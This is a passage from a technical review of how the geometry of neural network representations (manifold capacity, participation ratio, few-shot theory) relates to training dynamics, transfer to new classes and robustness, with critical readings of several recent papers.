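3. Separating: these alignments fall, and the manifolds move apart.
4. Stabilising: the alignment between centres falls a little further.

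The stages are a useful description, but one training set-up is weak evidence that networks generally go through them in that order. Chou and colleagues rescaled each measure so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest 1, which makes small changes look as large as big ones. Their printed definition of alignment averages dot products without dividing by the lengths of the vectors, so alignment could rise just because the activation vectors got longer. The 2026 paper does divide by the lengths.

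### Representation and readout at different speeds

Test accuracy depends on both the representation and the readout, which can improve at different times. *Two Speeds of Learning* separates their effects in two cases where accuracy changes in unusual ways during training. The first is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later.

Chou and colleagues induced grokking in small fully connected networks and transformers on three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining two permutations of five items, and finding the sign of the product of three hidden inputs. They computed N_crit for pairs of classes with 30 points each. N_crit is about 30 dimensions for two unstructured classes of that size, and a lower value means that the representation groups the points by class.

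During grokking, N_crit fell gradually from early in training, which means the representation was improving while test accuracy was still near chance. Roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the total fall on training examples, and 5 to 50 per cent of the fall on test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. One account holds that grokking happens when a network switches from lazy to rich learning, but N_crit should then have stayed level until test accuracy began to rise.

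The readout explains the delay in generalisation. Chou and colleagues measured how well the last hidden layer's table of dot products matched the labels, separately for training and test examples. A good match means that a new readout would quickly learn to fit the labels. Before grokking, the match was much better for training examples, so changes to the readout improved the fit more for those than for test examples. This difference shrank as the network began to generalise, and it was much smaller in versions of the tasks without grokking.

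A well-known example with MNIST digits was different. It uses unusually large initial weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. During the long delay before test accuracy rose, N_crit increased and the accuracy of a linear probe fell, so training was making the representation worse. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared. Similar accuracy curves can therefore occur whether the representation is steadily improving or getting worse.

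In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues or as networks get larger. Chou and colleagues studied double descent during training in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with up to 20 per cent of the labels wrong. While test accuracy was falling, N_crit rose and linear-probe accuracy stopped improving. The probe, which used correct labels, was also more accurate than the network, so the network's readout was making poor use of the representation.

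During the recovery, the representation matched the wrong labels better than the correct ones. Chou and colleagues concluded that the wrong labels had come to dominate changes to the readout. This explains the fall in accuracy better than it explains the recovery, because a stronger influence from wrong labels should not by itself improve test accuracy. The double descent disappeared when there were no wrong labels.

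Stephenson and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with 10 per cent of the labels scrambled. At the end of training, the manifold dimension of test images fell, rose and fell again as width increased, while the radius and centre correlation each changed steadily in one direction. They suggested that extra neurons let manifolds spread over more directions but also leave more room to separate them, and left the mechanism to future work.

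*Two Speeds of Learning* states in its main text that greater alignment between the axes of different classes makes the classes easier to separate, but states the opposite in an appendix. The theory of correlated manifolds by Wakhloo and colleagues supports the main text, since variation that classes share uses up fewer dimensions. The evidence from N_crit does not depend on which claim is correct.

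### Turning capacity into a training goal

*Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMCR, a method that uses no labels and trains networks to increase manifold capacity, which the studies above only measured. Each manifold consists of altered views of one photograph, such as crops with different colours, rather than all the photographs in a class.

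The full capacity calculation is too slow for this purpose, and training cannot easily follow its gradient. Yerxa and colleagues simplified it by assuming that the manifolds are ellipsoids with weakly correlated centres, and that capacity depends only on the product R√D and falls as it increases. The last assumption is reasonable only for small manifolds. They then set

R² = Σλᵢ² and D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²,

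where λᵢ is the standard deviation along axis i. Multiplying gives R√D = Σλᵢ. Apart from a constant factor, this is the nuclear norm of the matrix that holds the manifold's centred points. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure its extent along perpendicular directions.

The dimension formula uses standard deviations where the ellipsoid result uses variances. For the earlier ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long, the formula therefore gives a dimension of about 71 instead of 14. The two versions agree if the λᵢ describe the anchor points, as they do in an appendix to the paper, because the standard deviation of the anchor points along each axis of a small ellipsoid is proportional to the square of that axis's length. But the main text applies the formula to all the manifold's points, which gives the many short axes too much weight.

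The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, simplifies the problem further. The network turns each view into an output vector, which the method scales to length 1. The K vectors z₁, …, z_K for one photograph have an average, or centroid, c. Because every z has length 1,

average of ‖z_k − c‖² = 1 − ‖c‖².

A long centroid therefore means that the views lie close together. Yerxa and colleagues put the centroids of a batch of photographs into the columns of a matrix C and used the loss

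L = −‖C‖_*,

where ‖C‖_* is the nuclear norm of C. Training makes this norm as large as possible.

For two photographs whose centroids meet at an angle θ, the norm works out as

‖C‖_* = √(‖c₁‖² + ‖c₂‖² + 2‖c₁‖‖c₂‖ sin θ).

| Length of each centroid | Angle between them | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.41 |
| 1 | 60° | 1.93 |
| 1 | 90° | 2.00 |
| 0.87 | 90° | 1.73 |

The norm is largest when all views of a photograph coincide and different photographs have perpendicular centroids, so one term rewards both small manifolds and uncorrelated centres. It does not separately reward low-dimensional manifolds, because the same centroids give the same loss whether the views vary along one direction or twenty.

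### How well the loss works

Yerxa and colleagues used MMCR to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs for 100 epochs, then fixed its weights and trained a linear readout with labels. The readout's accuracy was 69.5 per cent with two views per photograph and 72.1 per cent with eight. The two-view result matched the best comparable methods, several of which scored between 69 and 69.5 per cent. SwAV, which also compares many crops of each photograph, reached the same 72.1 per cent. Most of MMCR's advantage over the other methods therefore came from using more views, which its loss can do with little extra computation.

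Yerxa and colleagues also used MMCR to train a ResNet-50 without max pooling on CIFAR-10, and measured its full mean-field capacity. The capacity was higher than that of networks trained with SimCLR or with Barlow Twins, a method that makes different output features uncorrelated. The differences appeared only in the last layers. The MMCR manifolds had a larger radius and a lower dimension than the others, although the MMCR loss directly rewards a small radius and not a low dimension. Yerxa and colleagues did not know why.

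The classes separated even though the loss doesn't use class labels. To find out how, Yerxa and colleagues computed weight gradients from batches that each contained only one class. The gradients were more similar for two batches from the same class than for two from different classes. They proposed that views of similar objects vary in similar ways, so the network compresses these views in similar ways and brings them together. This similarity within classes was small but measurable in the pixels.

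The ImageNet network also had the highest pooled participation ratio of the six compared, at 279. Barlow Twins had 252 and SwAV 164. The ratio did not track accuracy, since SwAV matched MMCR's accuracy with a much lower ratio. One would expect a high pooled ratio from a loss that spreads centroids over as many directions as possible, and it is compatible with the low dimension of the individual manifolds.

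*Towards an Improved Understanding and Utilization of Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (Schaeffer, Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the loss rewards two properties. The first is alignment, meaning that views of one photograph have the same output. The second is uniformity, meaning that the outputs for different photographs spread evenly over all directions. The paper also shows that outputs with these properties maximise a lower bound on the information that two views share. Other methods, including SimCLR, have much the same goals but are not based on a theory of capacity.

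The nuclear norm has an upper bound, which the centroids can reach only if they spread evenly. With B photographs and d output dimensions, the bound is B if B ≤ d and √(Bd) otherwise. Yerxa and colleagues used 2,048 photographs and 512 dimensions, so the centroids could not all be perpendicular. Reaching the maximum of 1,024 requires centroids of length 1 that spread equally over all 512 dimensions. Centroids in random directions come close to the bound unless B is near d, and fall about 15 per cent short when B equals d. Schaeffer, Lecomte and colleagues predicted and observed a similar peak in the training loss around B = d, so loss values are hard to compare between batch sizes.

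*Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) later applied a separate MMCR loss to each of three stages of an AlexNet, which were meant to correspond to the visual areas V1, V2 and V4. No gradient passed from one stage to another. The inputs were eight-frame videos, made by slowly shifting and resizing a crop of a still photograph. The first stage averaged its output over two frames, the second over four and the third over eight, so later stages had to ignore larger changes.

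Linear combinations of this network's outputs predicted the responses of macaque neurons in all three areas better than linear combinations of a supervised AlexNet's outputs did. They did about as well as combinations from an AlexNet trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. But a classifier built on the new network was substantially less accurate on ImageNet than the supervised AlexNet. Yerxa and colleagues noted that MMCR does not optimise capacity directly, because it assumes that manifolds are ellipsoids and makes other simplifications.

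### Does this support capacity as a diagnostic?

The success of MMCR gives some support to using capacity as a diagnostic. Networks trained on a crude approximation of capacity had high capacity under the full theory, and their features were useful for a task that was not part of the loss. This would be surprising if capacity were unrelated to useful features.

The support is weak, though, because the loss is so different from the measure. The loss has an optimum close to that of methods with other origins, and its accuracy with two views is no better than theirs. A good training goal also need not be a good diagnostic. To be a useful diagnostic, capacity would have to distinguish better networks from worse ones when none of them had been trained to increase it. A comparison of three training methods on CIFAR-10 is too small to test that.

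Training on scrambled labels raised the capacity of the random groups while the network became worse at recognising new images, which is a further reason for caution. MMCR also raises the capacity of the groups it is given. Its features are useful largely because each group contains crops of one photograph, which usually show the same object, unlike photographs that share a random label.

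## Do high capacity and low dimension predict better generalisation?

A hyperplane can separate class clouds more easily if they vary in few directions, so one might expect networks with low-dimensional classes to generalise better. Ansuini and colleagues found that ImageNet networks had higher test accuracy when the intrinsic dimension of their last hidden layer was lower. Several later studies instead linked higher dimension to better performance. But these studies measured different dimensions and tested different kinds of generalisation: to new images of the training classes, to classes the network had never seen, and to altered images.

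There is less evidence on capacity itself. Li and colleagues note that capacity does not directly give accuracy on new images, and suggest the margin as a substitute. The margin is the distance between the anchor points and the best separating hyperplane at a fixed number of classes per neuron. In ResNets, it grew about sevenfold from the pixels to the last hidden layer. This result compares layers within a network, so it does not show that networks with wider margins are more accurate.

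### Accuracy in 52 ImageNet networks

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, made up of 43 convolutional networks and nine transformers. Their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 58.1 to 85.8 per cent. Yadav computed each layer's pooled participation ratio from 2,000 images, once using ImageNet and once using CIFAR-10. The outcome being predicted appears to be ImageNet accuracy both times, because the study doesn't describe training these networks to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes.

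The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy. The partial correlations control for network size by first removing from both the measure and accuracy the part that the logarithm of the number of weights predicts.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-10, partial | ImageNet images | ImageNet, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio in the last layer | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Log of last-layer ratio over first-layer ratio | −0.64 | −0.72 | −0.65 | −0.71 |
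| Highest ratio in any layer | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Lowest ratio in any layer | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.39 |

More accurate networks thus ended with a higher dimension but also compressed more between the first layer and the last. This can happen if they start from a much higher dimension. For example, a network that goes from 200 to 40 compresses more than one that goes from 50 to 20, and still ends higher. The compression result therefore depends heavily on the first layer, where the participation ratio can change a hundredfold depending on how a researcher turns feature maps into vectors. Yadav does not describe how this was done.

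A high pooled ratio in the last layer also doesn't mean that the classes themselves are high-dimensional, since complete neural collapse would give a ratio of 999 for 1,000 classes. Yadav's results on text fit the idea that the ratio mainly reflects how far the classes have collapsed. Among eight transformers trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones, a lower ratio went with higher accuracy (correlation −0.96). Collapse would give a ratio of 1 on this task, and the best network had 1.27 and the worst 4.43. On a task with three classes, where collapse would give 2, the best network had 1.89 and the worst 5.21.

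The more accurate networks may therefore be closer to collapse, which would give them a higher ratio when there are many classes and a lower one when there are few. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't directly apply to the CIFAR-10 images, because the 52 networks had not learned those classes.

Yadav's other results are harder to explain. In 11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the last-layer ratio closely tracked accuracy, rising from 1.9 at 84.0 per cent to 4.2 at 95.3 per cent. But in a separate experiment with three of the same architectures, less accurate networks had much higher ratios. ResNet-18, for example, had a ratio of 4.1 at 94.4 per cent accuracy in the first experiment and 9.8 at 86.8 per cent in the second. Differences in training or measurement can evidently affect the ratio more than differences in architecture do.

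The 52 networks come from 13 families, and members of a family share design choices and often training methods, so the networks are not independent examples. Newer families such as ConvNeXt are more accurate for many reasons, any of which could also affect the ratio. Adjusting for the number of weights accounts for only one of these reasons.

### Does changing the dimension change accuracy?

Yadav also tried to show that dimension affects accuracy, by adding random noise to the last hidden layer of three trained CIFAR-10 networks. These were the results at the highest noise level:

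| Network | Ratio without noise | Ratio with noise | Accuracy without noise | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9.8 | 229 | 86.8% | −1.5 points |
| ResNet-34 | 9.2 | 226 | 85.9% | −1.7 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.0 | 676 | 88.4% | −75.7 points |

Across all networks and noise levels, the change in the participation ratio and the change in accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. Four types of noise gave similar correlations in ResNet-18. Yadav concluded that a rise in dimension causes the loss of accuracy.

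The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Noise in every neuron adds variance in every direction, which raises the participation ratio. The noise also pushes some images across the boundaries between classes, which lowers accuracy. The two changes would occur together even if dimension had no effect on accuracy.

A simple control would separate the effect of a higher participation ratio from the effect of noise on the readout. The readout of a ten-class network has ten weight vectors, which span at most ten of ResNet-18's 512 feature dimensions. Noise confined to the dimensions orthogonal to those vectors would raise the participation ratio about as much as noise in all 512, but it would leave every prediction unchanged.

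The sizes of the effects also count against a direct link between dimension and accuracy. ResNet-18 gained 219 dimensions but lost only 1.5 points of accuracy. Yadav attributes the much larger loss in DenseNet-121 to its many skip connections, which could spread small disturbances through the network. But the noise enters the last hidden layer, after those connections. More likely, the same amount of noise was larger relative to DenseNet's activations.

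Yadav then lowered the dimension by keeping only the strongest principal components of the last hidden layer. With nine components, the participation ratio fell by 1.4 to 1.7 and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of its original value in all three networks. With eight, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. This fits the geometry of ten classes, whose means span at most nine directions. Removing a direction that separates class means harms the readout far more than removing any other. In ResNet-18, going from nine components to eight lowered the participation ratio only from 8.1 to 7.4, so the ratio was a poor indicator of the drop in accuracy.

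### New classes for networks of similar accuracy

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou and colleagues asked whether the geometry of the training classes predicts how well a network's features work for new classes. They trained five families of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the optimiser and the random seed. All exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on the training images and reached 88 to 95 per cent on test images.

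The researchers then trained a linear probe on each network's last hidden layer to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100 or of ImageNet, with the ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Networks with similar CIFAR-10 accuracy often performed very differently on the new classes. Those with a lower effective dimension or a lower effective utility, both measured on CIFAR-10 classes, tended to do worse. The within-class participation ratio was also a strong predictor. CIFAR-10 accuracy, the sparsity of the activations and a measure of neural collapse were weaker or less consistent predictors.

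This direction is the opposite of what one would expect from capacity alone, since a lower dimension raises capacity. Chou and colleagues interpret it as overspecialisation. A network can reach the same accuracy with fewer features, including shortcuts such as recognising cows by the grass around them, and those features may be little use for other classes. For example, if every car had the same activation vector, no readout could tell one make from another.

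However, networks with random weights have a very high manifold dimension and generalise poorly, so a high dimension is not an advantage in itself. The rule applies only among trained networks with comparable accuracy on the classes they were trained on.

### A test on published weights

Chou and colleagues next took 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. They trained linear probes on nine other datasets and compared the results for the two sets. RegNetY-1.6GF, a convolutional network, shows how far they can differ:

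| | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.06 | 8.60 |
| Effective utility | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Probe accuracy, cat and dog breeds | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Probe accuracy, types of scene | 44.7% | 43.7% |
| Probe accuracy, car models | 53.9% | 40.6% |
| Probe accuracy, aircraft models | 42.8% | 25.9% |

Chou and colleagues' rule was to choose the weights with the higher effective dimension and utility, but only when both differences exceeded the estimation error. The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent). They report 15 pairs of weights with a prediction in their text but 14 in their table, and only 14 fits 126 comparisons on nine datasets.

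Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in only about 37 per cent of comparisons. That figure corresponds to 67 of 180, so it seems to cover all 20 pairs, including those for which the geometric rule made no prediction. On the 14 tabulated pairs, choosing by accuracy would have been right about 32 per cent of the time.

The geometric rule does less well against a fairer baseline, which is to always pick the older weights without measuring anything. That would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67 per cent, and the rule was right in seven more. The rule picked the older weights for 13 of the 14 pairs, so its advantage comes entirely from the other pair, Wide ResNet-50, where it picked the newer weights and was right on eight of the nine datasets.

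The test therefore mainly shows that the newer training methods improved ImageNet accuracy while making the frozen features less useful elsewhere, and that they usually lowered dimension and utility. Those methods included stronger data augmentation and softened labels, which could have affected transfer and geometry separately. Eight of the 14 pairs are RegNets, so the 126 comparisons are less varied than they might appear. The rule was right in 80 of 99 comparisons for convolutional networks but only 12 of 27 for vision transformers.

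The test also did not show that the GLUE measures are better than simpler ones. The within-class participation ratio, the neural collapse measure and several others, used alone or in pairs, were right 62 to 76 per cent of the time. Some of them slightly outperformed the combination of effective dimension and utility.

The results for individual datasets fit the idea of overspecialisation quite well. In the ten convolutional pairs where the rule picked the older weights, the older weights always did better on flowers, food, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. On cat and dog breeds, the newer weights did better in eight of the ten. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog but only a few of aircraft. Training that compresses each ImageNet class may therefore preserve differences between dog breeds, which are separate classes, but lose differences between aircraft in the same class.

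The disadvantage of the newer weights largely disappeared when Chou and colleagues trained all the weights further on flowers or cars. Both sets then reached similar accuracy, although the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

The rule also failed when the researchers tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as those with added noise, fog or lower contrast. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on these images, though not a reliable one, and the relation between geometry and performance changed with the type of corruption. Low dimension in the training classes is therefore a possible warning sign for tasks with new classes, but not for corrupted images of familiar classes.

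### Predicting responses in the visual cortex

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, tested a different outcome, how well a network's activations predict the brain's responses to images not used in the fitting. They measured each layer's participation ratio on natural images, pooled together. Layers with a higher ratio tended to better predict both monkey recordings and human brain scans. High dimension also went with better performance in learning new categories.

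The first result concerns resemblance to the brain, which need not make a network a better classifier. The second agrees with Chou and colleagues, although the two studies measured different dimensions. The main results so far compare as follows:

| Study | Dimension | Images used to measure it | Outcome that improved | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | Intrinsic, pooled | ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Lower |
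| Yadav | Participation ratio, pooled | ImageNet or CIFAR-10 | ImageNet accuracy | Higher |
| Chou and colleagues | Effective dimension and participation ratio, within class | Training classes | Linear-probe accuracy on new classes | Higher |
| Elmoznino and Bonner | Participation ratio, pooled | Natural images | Prediction of cortical responses, learning of new categories | Higher |

The first two studies found opposite relationships between dimension and the same outcome, but their results are compatible. Class means that spread over many linear directions can raise the participation ratio while the points around each mean stay close together, which keeps an intrinsic dimension low. The results on new classes need a different explanation, possibly a theory of learning from very few examples.

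### Why many dimensions help when examples are few

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) studied a simple readout. It averages the activation vectors of a few training images from each of two new classes to form two prototypes, then assigns a test image to the class with the nearer prototype. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet categories that the network had not been trained on. With activations from the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, accuracy on pairs of categories averaged 92.0 per cent with one training image per category and 98.6 per cent with five.

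Their theory treats each class as an ellipsoid. The error on test images of class a is the chance that a standard Gaussian number exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. The error is therefore 50 per cent for an SNR of 0, about 16 per cent for 1 and 2.3 per cent for 2. The main terms are

SNR = ½ × [d² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(mD) + v_b/m + v_a].

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of training examples per class.
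- R_a and R_b are the sizes of the two clouds, as root-mean-square distances from their centres.
- d² is the squared distance between the centres, divided by R_a².
- D is the participation ratio of class a.
- v_a and v_b measure how much each class varies along the line that joins the centres.

The second term in the numerator is a bias that lowers accuracy on the larger of two clouds, because the larger cloud's prototype tends to lie further from its true centre. In ResNet-50 with one example per class, a readout distinguishing two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, recognised 87 per cent of the prairie gentians but only 44 per cent of the plumbagos.

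The formula leaves out some smaller terms. *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a student paper by Kishida that reviews the derivation, notes that the terms that scale as 1/m² change the error by at most a few per cent when there are three or more examples.

The benefit of a high dimension comes from the term 1/(mD). Suppose there is one training example, which deviates from its class centre by a vector t, and a test image of the same class deviates by a vector e. The squared distance between them is

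‖e‖² + ‖t‖² − 2 e · t.

If the class varies along few directions, e and t may well point in nearly opposite directions, which puts the test image far from its own prototype. If the class varies along many directions, two random deviations are almost always close to perpendicular. The product e · t, divided by R_a², typically varies by 1/√D, which is 0.5 for four directions and 0.125 for 64. The distance to the correct prototype therefore becomes more predictable as D grows, and a small separation between the centres is then enough to classify most test images correctly.

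Capacity behaves in the opposite way for exactly the same clouds. Suppose the points of each class lie evenly on a sphere with a radius of 2, in units of the centre's distance from the origin, and different classes have perpendicular centres and perpendicular axes. Then d² is 0.5, and v_a and v_b are 0. The few-shot formula and the full ball formula for capacity give:

| Dimension | Error from one example | Error from four examples | Manifold capacity |
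|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 16% | 0.29 |
| 16 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.077 |
| 64 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 0.019 |

Raising the dimension from 4 to 64 cuts the one-example error by more than a factor of ten, but also cuts capacity by a factor of about fifteen. This is because few-shot error is an average, so extreme points have little effect on it if they are rare, while capacity depends on the most extreme points even when they are rare. If a random weight vector has a component of about 1 along each of a class's D axes, a typical point of the class shifts the weighted sum by about R from its value at the centre, whatever the dimension, while the most extreme point shifts it by about R√D.

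The comparison holds the radius fixed, but in a real network, a layer that lowers the dimension may also reduce the radius of the classes or move their centres apart. Few-shot learning can then improve despite the lower dimension. Sorscher and colleagues saw this in the last layers of trained networks, where dimension fell but the distance between centres grew sharply relative to the radius. In earlier layers, few-shot learning improved mainly because dimension rose and the classes varied less along the lines between their centres.

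The geometric property behind differences in accuracy can also differ between networks and brains. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, used the same theory to compare regions of the human visual cortex. Differences in few-shot accuracy between regions came from the distance between class centres, whereas differences across most layers of artificial networks came from dimension. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applied the theory to networks that had to recognise abstract rules in images. It likewise treats higher dimension as one of three separate ways to improve generalisation, along with better-separated centres and less variation along the line between them.

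### How far the few-shot theory explains the findings

The theory shows that low dimension can help one task and harm another. It does not fully explain why Chou and colleagues found worse transfer at low dimension, because their linear probes learned from many examples, such as the 750 training images per class in the food dataset. High dimension helps through the term 1/(mD), which shrinks towards zero as m, the number of training examples per class, grows. Sorscher and colleagues describe this benefit as unique to few-shot learning.

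For large m, only v_a, the variation along the line between the centres, remains, and it tends to be smaller when a class spreads over more directions. This variation limits only the prototype readout, because a linear probe can learn to tilt its hyperplane away from the directions in which the classes vary. A more plausible explanation of the probe results is therefore overspecialisation, in which the layer has lost differences that the new classes depend on.

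The two studies also measured different clouds, since the D in the few-shot formula describes the new classes, while Chou and colleagues measured the training classes. Sorscher and colleagues found that new and training classes had largely similar geometry in ResNet-50, which was trained on 1,000 classes. The similarity may be weaker in a network that has learned only the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

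Studies also disagree about whether ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on new categories. Sorscher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and few-shot accuracy on new categories, across network designs from AlexNet to recent ResNets. Chou and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to transfer. The range of networks compared probably explains much of the disagreement. AlexNet and ResNet-50 differ greatly in the quality of their features, which affects both kinds of accuracy. Two sets of weights for the same architecture differ by only a few points on ImageNet, so a change in training method that favours the familiar classes can easily reverse their order on new ones.

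### Small perturbations of single images

A network may also have to cope with small changes to a familiar image. An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually invisible to people, that someone has calculated to make the network give a wrong answer. Dapello and colleagues, in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, compared several versions of ResNet-50:

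- a standard network;
- a network with adversarial training, which includes perturbed images among the training examples;
- two networks whose first layers imitate the visual area V1 and add random noise to their output, one with noise like that of real neurons and one with Gaussian noise.

The researchers first measured class clouds, using 50 ImageNet classes of 50 images each. Capacity in the last hidden layer rose and fell with accuracy across the networks and across perturbation strengths. Stronger perturbations made the class clouds wider (measured by R√D) and their centres more correlated. These changes were largest in the standard network and smallest in the adversarially trained one. In this small set of networks, higher capacity therefore went with better performance on new images of known classes, whether clean or perturbed.

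However, a class cloud does not show how a network treats any one image. Two networks could have equal class capacity even if one maps all perturbed copies of a photograph to nearly the same point and the other scatters them widely within the class. Dapello and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by comparing networks with equal class capacity. They measured the clouds of single images by perturbing each of 100 photographs in 50 ways.

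These clouds kept roughly the same width from layer to layer in the adversarially trained network but grew in the standard one. They also grew in the noisy networks, even though those networks resist small perturbations better than the standard one. At the noisy layer, the clouds of different photographs became highly entangled. Keeping single-image clouds narrow is therefore not the only way to make a network robust.

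The noisy networks seem to tolerate small perturbations because the perturbed activations overlap with the clean ones. A small perturbation only moves the activation vector within the cloud that the clean image already forms, and the later layers have learned to classify the whole cloud the same way. To check this, the researchers trained linear classifiers on activations at the noisy layer to tell clean copies of an image from perturbed ones. The classifiers made many errors when the perturbations were small. As the perturbations grew, the two clouds became easier to tell apart and the network's accuracy fell.

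Another piece of their evidence is weaker. They divided the capacity for perturbed single-image clouds by the capacity for clean ones, and this ratio stayed stable in the noisy networks under small perturbations. But in a network without noise, a clean image is a single point with the maximum capacity of 2, so any perturbation must lower the ratio. A noisy network starts from a lower capacity, which leaves less room for it to fall.

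In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, raising the noise level hid larger perturbations but also widened the class clouds at the noisy layer and lowered their capacity. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as noise increased, while accuracy on perturbed images was highest at an intermediate noise level.
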